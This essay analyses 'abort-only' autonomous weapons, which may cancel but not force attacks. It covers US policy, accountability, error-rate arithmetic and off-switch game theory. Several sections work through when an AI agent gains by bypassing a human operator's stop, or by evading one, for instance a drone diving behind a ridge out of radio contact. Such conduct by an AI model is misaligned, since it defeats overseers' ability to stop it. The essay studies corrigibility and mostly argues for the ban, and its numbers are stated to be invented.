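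Motives are different, because an attack on a military radar is no less lawful when the operator is angry. Fear is also often reasonable. An operator whose friend is flying the first aircraft into the valley has good reason to sound frightened, and the army may need the strike most at that moment. Grimal and Pollard offer no evidence that software could tell this fear from the kind that distorts judgment. Even a perfect detector of bad motives would make the agent abort a necessary attack if someone ordered it for a bad reason. It would be better for the agent to report suspected revenge to the commander and judge only the target.

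"Best practice" is also too vague a ground for refusal. Commanders constantly choose between lawful options that carry different risks, and an agent that rejected every option except the one it ranked highest would in effect be commanding the operation. A specific limit in the rules of engagement, such as a no-strike area, is a better ground because a human with authority has already set it.

### The case for obedience

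Military plans work only if each unit can rely on the others to follow orders. Aircraft may enter a valley, for example, because their pilots have been told that the radar there will be destroyed. Human soldiers also refuse orders, but rarely, and a commander can argue with them. Different soldiers also object to different things, whereas a thousand drones running the same software may all refuse at once, for the same bad reason, on the morning of an offensive. An enemy who learns what triggers a refusal can also cause one deliberately, perhaps by parking a civilian bus beside each radar.

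The people who write the refusal criteria also gain power over operations. Criteria written years before a war, possibly by a contractor, could block an attack that the commander on the spot considers lawful and necessary. Whoever wrote them may be harder to identify than a general who vetoes an attack. A ministry could restrict a campaign it disliked by tightening a threshold, without giving an order that anyone could challenge. In a less law-abiding state, the criteria could make weapons refuse to fire on one political faction but not another.

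These are strong objections, and testing alone doesn't answer them. The most promising reply is to let the agent refuse only orders that would break a limit a human commander has set or accepted for the mission. If the commander excludes a town and the operator later orders an attack inside it, two human orders conflict, and the agent follows the commander's. Such a refusal enforces the chain of command, and it is easier to predict because the commander read the limit before launch.

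Some judgments will not fit this pattern. A commander can also accept the limit "Do not attack if civilian harm would be excessive", but the agent has to decide what it means for this particular bus. The more interpretation a limit needs, the more power passes to the people who wrote and trained the software. An army that takes the objection seriously should therefore prefer plain conditions, such as aborting if any bus is within a set distance of the target, even though these will sometimes be wrong. It should also plan for mass refusals, since every drone could share a fault however well the limits are written.

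### What American policy allows

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. American policy therefore requires a form of machine abort that serves the intentions of the people in charge. The directive neither grants nor forbids a power to refuse an order that the operator still wants carried out. It also adopts the Pentagon's principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This supports a binding stop but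 does not explicitly ban continuing after one.

In NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered this directive to be updated by 3 September. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so there is no new public wording on stopping or refusing. The Pentagon may have issued the update privately, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

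The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A drone is not part of that succession, which counts against giving it a veto. But a drone that enforces its commander's limits arguably upholds the chain of command better than one that obeys any operator who exceeds them. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A stop order that always works would fit this requirement well.

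The memorandum's clearest restriction is on companies. No company may have the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic, which had wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company by the start of October, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

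The dispute was over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. It didn't settle whether the military may build limits into its own weapons. A contractor-written refusal criterion that the Pentagon could neither inspect nor change would probably violate the memorandum. The same criterion could be acceptable if the Pentagon owned it and a commander had approved it. Anyone specifying an abort-only weapon for American forces should therefore treat the refusal criteria as government property from the start.

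The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply any. Rules on refusal would be a natural part of such guidelines.

Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a summer committee vote approving such rules, but they bind the Pentagon only if they become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command would be well placed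 to measure how often an agent refuses wrongly. Only the Senate's version included this provision, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would.

### A machine may still decide to attack

Many critics of autonomous weapons would consider all this irrelevant. They object to machines choosing whom to kill, and a machine that can abort an attack still makes that choice. The abort-only rule doesn't change this when the operator is out of the loop, and when the operator is on the loop, an attack can still go ahead if the operator does nothing.

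Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", a phrase without an agreed definition. It usually means that a person understands the situation well enough to judge the attack, has time to intervene and can be held responsible. The Pentagon's looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't require a human to approve each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human to act as a fail-safe, be accountable for the attack and make the moral decision behind it. The abort-only rule strengthens the fail-safe but leaves the other two roles unfilled unless the design also requires human approval of each target.

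The objection is therefore correct about the rule on its own, but an army can meet much of it by keeping a human in the loop, as the drone's table of authorities does. The operator then decides whether to attack, and the agent can only cancel an attack. A critic could fairly reply that the operator is approving a target the machine found, based on an image the machine selected. An army under pressure could also drop the approval step and still truthfully advertise the weapon as abort-only.

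Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Their latest UN conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

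The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty might allow an abort-only drone that targets radars, but it would ban one that targets soldiers, no matter how readily it aborted.

### Who answers for a wrongful abort

Suppose the agent was wrong and the truck did carry a military radar, which then guides a missile onto the first aircraft. Failing to attack is rarely a war crime, so the error would usually be a matter for military discipline or the contract with the manufacturer. A soldier who wrongly refused the order could face a court martial. Grimal and Pollard ask what the equivalent would be for a machine, and concede that losing leave or pay would be unlikely to motivate it. They suggest simply reprogramming it. This may save the next aircraft, but it holds nobody accountable for the loss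 of the first.

Arkin's override at least produces two signatures when people force an attack. Under the abort-only rule nobody can force one, so an army has to assign responsibility for refusals before the mission. If an out-of-date map caused the refusal, the people who maintain the map should answer for it, perhaps along with the commander who accepted the map. If the agent misread the camera picture, but at a rate no higher than its tests had predicted, the official who approved that rate is responsible, along with any commander who relied on one drone without a backup. If the manufacturer had concealed a higher error rate, it should answer for the refusal. Investigators can separate these cases only if the drone records what it detected and which limit it applied.

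A wrongful stop by the operator needs gentler treatment. The operator may have had one second to react to a blurred shape, and the design deliberately does not require a reason. If the army punishes honest mistakes of this kind, operators will hesitate to stop an attack the next time a bus appears. The army should punish only those who stop attacks dishonestly or recklessly.

The agent's power to refuse shouldn't excuse wrongful engagements either. An operator who bombs a weather radar may argue that the agent could have objected. Grimal and Pollard doubt that deploying a machine that checks targets would reduce the commander's own duty, and they are surely right, since otherwise adding the machine's check would weaken the commander's.

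One official should answer both for aircraft lost because the agent refused and for civilians killed because it did not. If two offices split this responsibility, the one blamed for lost aircraft will press for an agent that rarely refuses, and the one blamed for civilian deaths will press for an agent that refuses at the slightest doubt. The threshold for refusal will then depend on which office has more influence, and it will probably change after every accident.

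## Counting the errors the rule removes and the errors it adds

An official who answers for both civilian deaths and lost aircraft needs a rough estimate of how often the abort-only rule will cause or prevent each. Under the rule, an attack goes ahead only if the operator and the agent both approve it, and either can be wrong. A wrongful attack therefore requires both to make a mistake, while a mistake by either one can block a proper attack, meaning one that is lawful and needed. As a result, the rule reduces wrongful attacks but increases wrongful aborts.

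### A thousand proposed attacks

Suppose an army considers 1,000 attacks, of which 50 would be wrongful and 950 proper. The operator approves 10 percent of the wrongful attacks and rejects 5 percent of the proper ones. The agent approves 8 percent of the wrongful attacks and rejects 6 percent of the proper ones. These numbers are invented.

Assume for now that the errors are independent, so an operator's mistake about a target doesn't make the agent any more likely to get that target wrong. The chance that both approve a wrongful attack is then the product of their separate chances:

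wrongful attacks carried out = 50 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.4

Wrongful aborts nearly add up instead. The only correction is for the few proper attacks that both reject, which a plain sum would count twice:

proper attacks lost = 950 × (0.05 + 0.06 − 0.05 × 0.06) = 101.65

The same method gives the results for other arrangements.

| Whose approval an attack needs | Wrongful attacks carried out | Proper attacks lost |
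|---|---|---|
| The operator's | 5 | 47.5 |
| The agent's | 4 | 57 |
| Both (abort-only rule) | 0.4 | 101.65 |
| Either one's | 8.6 | 2.85 |

The fractions are long-run averages, so 0.4 means two wrongful attacks in every 5,000 proposals. The first row describes an agent that always obeys, and the second describes one that may also continue against a stop order. Compared with the operator alone, the abort-only rule prevents 92 percent of the wrongful attacks but more than doubles the number of proper attacks lost.

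When a human is on the loop, silence counts as approval, so the operator would probably let through more than 10 percent of the wrongful attacks and block fewer than 5 percent of the proper ones.

### How much worse a wrongful attack must be

Adding the agent's veto to the operator's judgment prevents 4.6 wrongful attacks but also stops 54.15 proper ones, so the veto is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least about 11.8 times as bad as a lost proper one. Most people would accept that trade to avoid bombing a bus if it meant missing a parked truck, but they might not if it meant missing a radar that was about to bring down a troop aircraft.

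The break-even figure depends heavily on how many of the proposals are wrongful. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrongful, it would rise to about 61, because the agent would have few wrongful attacks to stop but about as many legitimate ones to abort by mistake. With 200 wrongful proposals, it would fall to about 2.5. An army with poor intelligence therefore has the most to gain from the veto, if the agent doesn't rely on the same intelligence.

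The break-even figure of 12 also depends on every refused attack being lost for good. But the drone can circle and try again, or the army can send another weapon. If the army later carries out four in five of the proper attacks that the agent blocked, the figure falls to about 2.4. This estimate is too optimistic, since second attempts will also bring back some of the wrongful attacks that the agent stopped. Even so, a spare weapon nearby can matter as much as a more accurate agent.

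The ratio is for choosing a design before anyone knows which attacks will go wrong. A commander cannot use it to weigh up an attack already known to be unlawful.

### The same trade-off in companies and on oil platforms

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, compared ways for organisations to trade off rejecting good projects against accepting bad ones. They call an organisation a *hierarchy* if it accepts a project only when every evaluator approves, and a *polyarchy* if it accepts a project when any one evaluator does. An abort-only weapon and its human operator form a two-member hierarchy in this sense, although neither outranks the other. The either-one row of the table is a polyarchy.

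Which structure is better depends on how good the evaluators are, how many of the proposals are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) proved that for a committee of any fixed size, the best number of required approvals never goes down as false acceptances become more harmful relative to false rejections. This supports the abort-only rule for attacks where a mistake would kill many civilians, but supports it much less for defending against an incoming missile.

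Safety engineers build the same logic into shutdown systems. An oil pipeline may have two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system, because one working valve is enough. A valve closing when nothing is wrong is called a *spurious trip*. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". Two valves, for example, cause about twice as many spurious trips as one.

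IEC 61508, one of the main safety standards, classes a spurious trip, in which a safety system activates needlessly, as a safe failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that it can still be dangerous, as when an airbag goes off while someone is driving. Spurious trips also reduce production and make people lose confidence in the system. A weapon designer should therefore count wrongful aborts as failures in their own right and not assume that a drone is safe because it has stopped attacking.

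### When both make the same mistake

The figure of 0.4 wrongful attacks depends on independence, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. What matters is how often the agent approves the particular wrongful attacks that the operator has also approved. Call this share *c*. The operator approves five wrongful attacks, so:

wrongful attacks carried out = 5 × c

If the agent's errors are independent of the operator's, c is the agent's ordinary miss rate of 8 percent. If the agent instead misses 60 percent of what the operator missed, 3 wrongful attacks remain. The veto then prevents only 2 wrongful attacks while still blocking 54.15 legitimate ones, and the break-even figure rises from 12 to 27.

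The agent is as accurate as before. It still approves four wrongful attacks, but three of them are now attacks that the operator also approved. An army that tests the agent by itself will measure the same 8 percent whether the agent's errors are independent of the operator's or shared, so it could put far too much trust in double approval. With independent errors, about 1 in 2,100 of the attacks that both approve is wrongful. With the shared error, it is about 1 in 280, compared with 1 in 180 for the operator alone.

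Overlapping errors can also help, because the veto blocks fewer additional proper attacks when the operator and the agent reject the same ones. If the agent rejects 60 percent of the proper attacks that the operator rejects, while keeping its overall rate of 6 percent, the veto blocks only 28.5 proper attacks that the operator would have approved. Combined with the 60 percent overlap in wrongful approvals, this lowers the break-even figure to about 14. But one overlap doesn't imply the other, so an army needs to measure them separately. A stale database may lead both the operator and the agent to approve an attack on a school without affecting how they judge a blurred truck. Lundteigen and Rausand give the mechanical example that a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

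Engineers describe shared failures with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that share a cause with failures in other components. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for different kinds of equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. In the weapon's case, if 15 percent of the agent's wrongful approvals had a cause that also misled the operator, and the rest were independent, the army would carry out about 0.9 wrongful attacks instead of 0.4.

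An operator and an agent differ more than two identical valves do, so these percentages don't carry over directly. A scale from human reliability analysis may fit better. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a method that sorts the dependence between successive errors into five levels, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the chance of a second error is halfway between its normal value and certainty. For the agent that would be (0.08 + 1) / 2, or 54 percent, so the invented 60 percent is severe but within the range that analysts already plan for.

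### How target lists and sensors create shared error

In May 1999, an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after several layers of review had approved the target. The director of central intelligence explained the mistake to Congress in CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office. An intelligence officer tried to locate it from its street address and picked a building about 300 metres away. Later reviewers checked the coordinates against a database into which an analyst had entered those same coordinates. They also looked for embassies nearby, but every database they used listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away.

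Adding another reviewer with access to the same databases would not have helped. The only person who raised a doubt was an officer with no regular role in the targeting. He was a useful check because he had different information: he remembered seeing a different location for the office a few years earlier. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way, but he failed to stop the strike.

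Something similar happened on 28 February 2026, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the target data still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that this classification went into Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that human reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the target.

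Some military staff expected Maven to flag stale information, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This kind of check can have a much lower c than one that only confirms a target is on the list.

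Shared sensors cause a less obvious version of the problem. The operator of the drone in the valley sees only what the drone's camera shows, so fog or a good decoy can fool both the operator and the agent. Some targets are also hard to identify. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with AI, notes that the tumours radiologists find difficult to diagnose in breast scans are also difficult for AI. The operator may also look less carefully, and so make more errors, because the agent is checking too.

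A more capable agent doesn't necessarily solve this. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a human and an AI who draw clues from one fixed pool. If the human has seen half the pool, then on average half of the AI's clues duplicate the human's, however many the AI collects. To reduce that share, the agent needs clues from outside the pool, such as a second type of sensor or a recent photograph that the people who compiled the target list never used.

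### Which error rates anyone knows

There appears to be no public data on how often operators and agents approve wrongful attacks when they judge the same real targets. The available numbers come from simulations and from other fields.

People under pressure quite often fire when they should not. In realistic shooting simulations, *Heart rate of fire* found false-alarm rates of about 20 percent in two types of scenario and 6 percent in a third. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* describes a close-combat exercise in which 6 of 24 participants fired on an unarmed but aggressive person, and 2 fired on an unarmed, passive one. An operator watching a video feed is in less danger, so these rates are only a rough guide. If operators approved 20 percent of wrongful attacks, the agent's veto would have twice as many mistakes to catch, and with independent errors the break-even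 figure would halve to about 6.

Figures for the agent are even harder to use. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. That single figure combines the two errors that the calculation must separate, and it wasn't measured on a drone's veto. The same article quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. An agent that refused every target it couldn't recognise might therefore reject half of the proper attacks instead of 6 percent. The break-even figure would then be about 98, and hardly any army would accept the veto. An agent that objects only when it recognises something protected, such as a bus, would reject far fewer proper attacks.

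*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a good reason to distrust claims that it did. But counts of civilian deaths still don't show how often a human and a machine approved the same mistake, because deaths can rise when an army attacks more often as well as when it chooses worse targets.

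Optimists tend to assume that such overlaps are small. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the failure rates of a researcher who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI that spots 70 percent to get a joint failure rate of 6 percent. This is the same multiplication that gave 0.4 wrongful attacks, and it also leaves out false alarms.

Studies have found that errors overlap more than they would if they were independent. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models judged the same images for signs of fakery. The correlation between a human's and a model's correctness was 0.26 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they are right and wrong on the same images. If the operator's and agent's errors on wrongful attacks had a correlation of 0.3, the agent would miss about a third of the wrongful attacks the operator missed, leaving 1.6. *The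 uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) directly measured a similar overlap, though between two related programs. One detector of AI-written text missed 36 percent of the texts the other missed, but only 4 percent of those the other caught.

A third is therefore a reasonable guess for c when the two judges look at an image and neither relies on a bad list. The break-even figure would then be about 16. But an agent that trusts a shared target list will miss every error that comes from it. Suppose two of the operator's five mistakes came from the list. The agent would miss both of them and a third of the other three, for a total of three out of five, which is the 60 percent in the example.

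An army could replace these guesses with a test. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a "paired-error audit", in which a hospital compares the mistakes of doctors and AI on the same cases. An army could similarly show recorded scenes with known answers to operators and agents separately. It would need many scenes with wrongful targets, because c has to be estimated from the ones an operator mistakenly approves, and an operator who approves 10 percent makes only 100 mistakes in 1,000 such scenes. The testers should also leave errors in the target list uncorrected, since those are the shared errors they most need to find.

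### Adding a third judge

Engineers often reduce false shutdowns by installing three sensors and shutting the system down only when at least two signal a problem. The arrangement still works if one sensor fails to react or reacts for no reason. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a similar scheme for human and AI judgments, in which a second human breaks the tie if the first human and the machine disagree. On six datasets, covering tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to geopolitical forecasting, the scheme was more accurate than a vote among three humans but less accurate than the machine alone.

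In the example with 1,000 attacks, if a second operator with the same error rates as the first broke ties and all errors were independent, the army would carry out 1.2 wrongful attacks and lose only 7.8 proper ones. This would be a large improvement, but a tie-breaker violates the abort-only rule, because the second operator and the agent could together outvote the first operator's stop. Letting the second operator overrule only the agent would avoid this, but it would again let the operators force an attack the agent had refused. Independence is also doubtful, because in five of Berger and colleagues' six datasets, humans' decisions were more correlated with each other than with the machine's. A second operator may well repeat the first one's mistake.

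The army could instead keep the rule but build the agent from two programs and let it abort only if both signal an abort. If each program has the agent's original error rates and all errors are independent, the army carries out 0.8 wrongful attacks and loses 50.7 proper ones, only about three more than with the operator alone.

Real programs would do worse than this because they share errors. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Their statistical model assumes an underlying score behind each vote, and they estimated that these scores had a correlation of about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. This doesn't mean that one model misses 60 percent of what another misses. Putting 0.6 into their statistical model gives about 0.7 wrongful attacks and 65 lost ones for the two-program agent, if the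 operator's errors remain independent. The break-even figure is about 4, still far better than 12. Pairing two runs of the same model is nearly useless because their votes were almost perfectly correlated. Choosing better models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when they come from different companies.

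If a weapon aborts only when both programs object, an error in the target list can stop it from aborting. Suppose one program checks the list and the other compares recent satellite photographs. If the list wrongly calls a school a military base, the first program will not object, so the weapon will not abort even if the second program does. It would be better to require two objections when the doubt comes from a blurred picture, and only one when new evidence contradicts the list.

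## Pricing the ban on continuing when the operator's stop is wrong

Under the abort-only rule, the agent must obey the operator's stop even when it is wrong. In the example of 1,000 proposed attacks, the operator wrongly rejects 47.5 proper ones. An agent whose errors are independent of the operator's would have approved about 45 of those. If it could continue against a stop, it would carry out those 45, along with 3.6 wrongful attacks that the operator rightly stopped. The ban therefore blocks about 12 proper attacks for each wrongful one.

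Those totals come from fixed error rates. A capable agent could instead assess for each attack whether the operator's judgment was worth waiting for, but that assessment could also be wrong.

### Acting, waiting and switching off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. In their model, the robot is considering one action, which is worth some amount U to the human. U can be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

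- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which pays U.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which pays U, or switches the robot off, which pays 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so they disagree only when one of them is mistaken. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

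A perfectly rational human allows the action only when it is worth doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for this human's decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value U could be positive or negative. This holds even for a very confident robot. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −40 otherwise, acting at once is worth 9.5 on average, and waiting is worth 9.9 because the human blocks the action in the −40 case.

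The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. The model's "noisily rational" human errs more often when less is at stake, and allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value, so it roughly measures the human's good sense. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits for the human's decision if it is uncertain and the human is sensible, but not if it is confident and the human is erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

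The abort-only rule removes the robot's first choice, acting, and keeps the other two, waiting and switching off. In this game, "acting" means acting in a way that the human can't stop. A drone that circles until the operator approves its target is waiting. A drone that dives while the operator can still call it off is also waiting, but it treats silence as permission. Switching off corresponds to an abort.

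### What the ban costs when the agent is right

Suppose an attack is worth +10 if the truck carries a military radar and −40 if it carries a weather radar. The agent puts the chance of a weather radar at 0.1, and the operator judges either kind of truck correctly with probability q. The numbers are invented, and the single q is a simplification similar to one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which gives the human a fixed probability of acting rationally. The agent's two main options are worth:

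bypassing = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

waiting = 0.9 × q × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 40 = 13q − 4

Waiting is better if the operator's reliability, q, is above 9/13, or about 69 percent. Below that, an agent that maximises the expected payoff will bypass the operator. At q = 0.6, waiting has an expected payoff of 3.8, so the ban reduces the expected payoff by 1.2 per attack. The reduction is 2.5 if the operator is no better than a coin toss.

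The calculation gives the same answer if the agent hears the operator's decision before considering whether to ignore it. At q = 0.6, the operator stops 42 percent of attacks. Even this operator's stop raises the chance of a weather radar from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Continuing after a stop is then worth about 2.9, which is 1.2 when averaged over all attacks (42 percent of 2.9).

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers determine the robot's choice, whatever the shape of its belief. They are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each of those two cases. The analysis can therefore include an operator who is better at one kind of judgment than the other. With the operator in the earlier example, who approved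 10 percent of wrongful attacks and rejected 5 percent of proper ones, waiting is worth 8.15, so a sensible agent would wait anyway and the ban would sacrifice no value. The ban reduces expected value only when the operator is doing badly, perhaps because the picture is blurred or because one person is watching ten munitions.

When an operator has one second to react to a blurred shape, an army can't rely on the agent's incentives to make it obey. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a robot which learns its human's preferences will shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An operator with so little time and information will sometimes request one, so the ban has to be a rule and can't be left to the agent's own calculation.

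### What the ban saves when the agent is overconfident

So far, the agent's estimate of the risk has been correct. Suppose it still believes the chance of a weather radar is 0.1, but the true chance is 0.3, perhaps because the enemy has started parking its trucks next to weather stations. The table gives the average payoffs when the operator is right 60 percent of the time.

| Agent's choice | True risk 0.1 | True risk 0.3 |
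|---|---|---|
| Bypass the operator | 5 | −5 |
| Wait for the operator | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 |

The agent is in the right-hand column but judges that it is in the middle one, so it would bypass the operator if allowed. Bypassing loses 5 and waiting loses 0.6, so the ban reduces the loss by 4.4. That is nearly four times the loss the ban causes when the agent is right. An agent with a correct estimate of the risk would abort, which the rule allows.

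This is the main argument for the ban, and it holds even if the operator isn't good and the agent isn't wildly mistaken. At q = 0.6, the ban is worthwhile once the true risk exceeds 1 in 7, so an agent that estimates 10 percent only has to be wrong by a little over four percentage points. The ban is also worthwhile if the agent's estimate is usually right but the true risk is 30 percent in more than about a fifth of cases.

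The agent is also likely to be overconfident in the cases where the ban matters. Without the ban, it would bypass the operator when its risk estimate is low, and some estimates are low because they are mistaken. Rechecking the calculation doesn't help, since the agent would use the same estimate.

The agent can also underrate the operator. If it believes q is 0.6 when q is really 0.9, it will bypass the operator for a payoff of 5 when waiting would have been worth 7.7.

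*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a particular loss as a gain. Half the time the error matters, and the robot then ignores a shutdown instruction and causes a loss of 50. The expected loss from the error is therefore 2.5. The most anyone can win is 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever instructions they give. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an average of +0.9 by ordering the safer option and then a shutdown, because a working robot earns 1 this way and a faulty one does no harm.

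The loss returns if the robot can avoid the place where the human could shut it down. A drone might do this by starting its dive behind a ridge that blocks the radio, without ever disobeying a stop. The ban therefore has to cover ways of avoiding a stop as well as open disobedience. (Making it binding on an agent that has been trained to complete missions is a separate problem.)

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their robot receives a series of orders and tries to infer what the human wants. If its model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, and total obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. But in their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about could do worse than an obedient one. A weapon could easily have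 this fault. For example, if the operator stops an attack because a local truce has just begun, an agent with no concept of a truce will wrongly infer that the operator has misjudged a radar.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks whether each order fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. Carey objects that a robot which confuses two different actions could pass this test and still do harm.

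For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience. This supports only half of the abort-only rule, because an obedient agent would also carry out orders to attack. The case for letting the agent disobey a "go" but not a "stop" has to come from the stakes. In the example, wrongly refusing to attack forgoes 10, while wrongly continuing loses 40.

### When the argument from overconfidence fails

The argument is weakest if the operator makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 and both rely on a faulty target list, so the operator stops only 10 percent of the wrongful attacks but 40 percent of the proper ones. Waiting is then worth −6.6, compared with −5 for bypassing the operator. Although the agent is badly overconfident, the ban makes the result 1.6 worse because most of the operator's stops block proper attacks. With these numbers, the operator has to stop at least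 23 percent of the wrongful attacks for the ban to be worthwhile.

It also fails if missing a target would do great harm. If the radar is about to guide a missile onto a troop aircraft, a proper attack might be worth 100 instead of 10. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 and the original operator is right 60 percent of the time about either kind of truck. Bypassing is then worth 58 and waiting 37.2, so the ban loses 20.8 even though the agent has underestimated the risk by a factor of three. An army that expects many attacks like this needs a better operator or a second weapon, or should accept that people will sometimes die because of the ban.

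Finally, the agent may be well calibrated. To test this, an army would need cases in which the operator says stop and the agent is confident that the operator is wrong. Good average accuracy is weak evidence about those cases, which may be rare in any set of recordings. I expect most armies to lack this evidence for years, which favours starting with the ban.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

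Both parties can be perfectly rational and the robot may still do better by bypassing the human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a game about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. An assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

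| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the human agrees. The code doesn't run half the time, so the overall average payoff is 1.

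The assistant does best if it runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average, and the human can now block modern code on version 1.0. This plan raises the overall average to 7/4.

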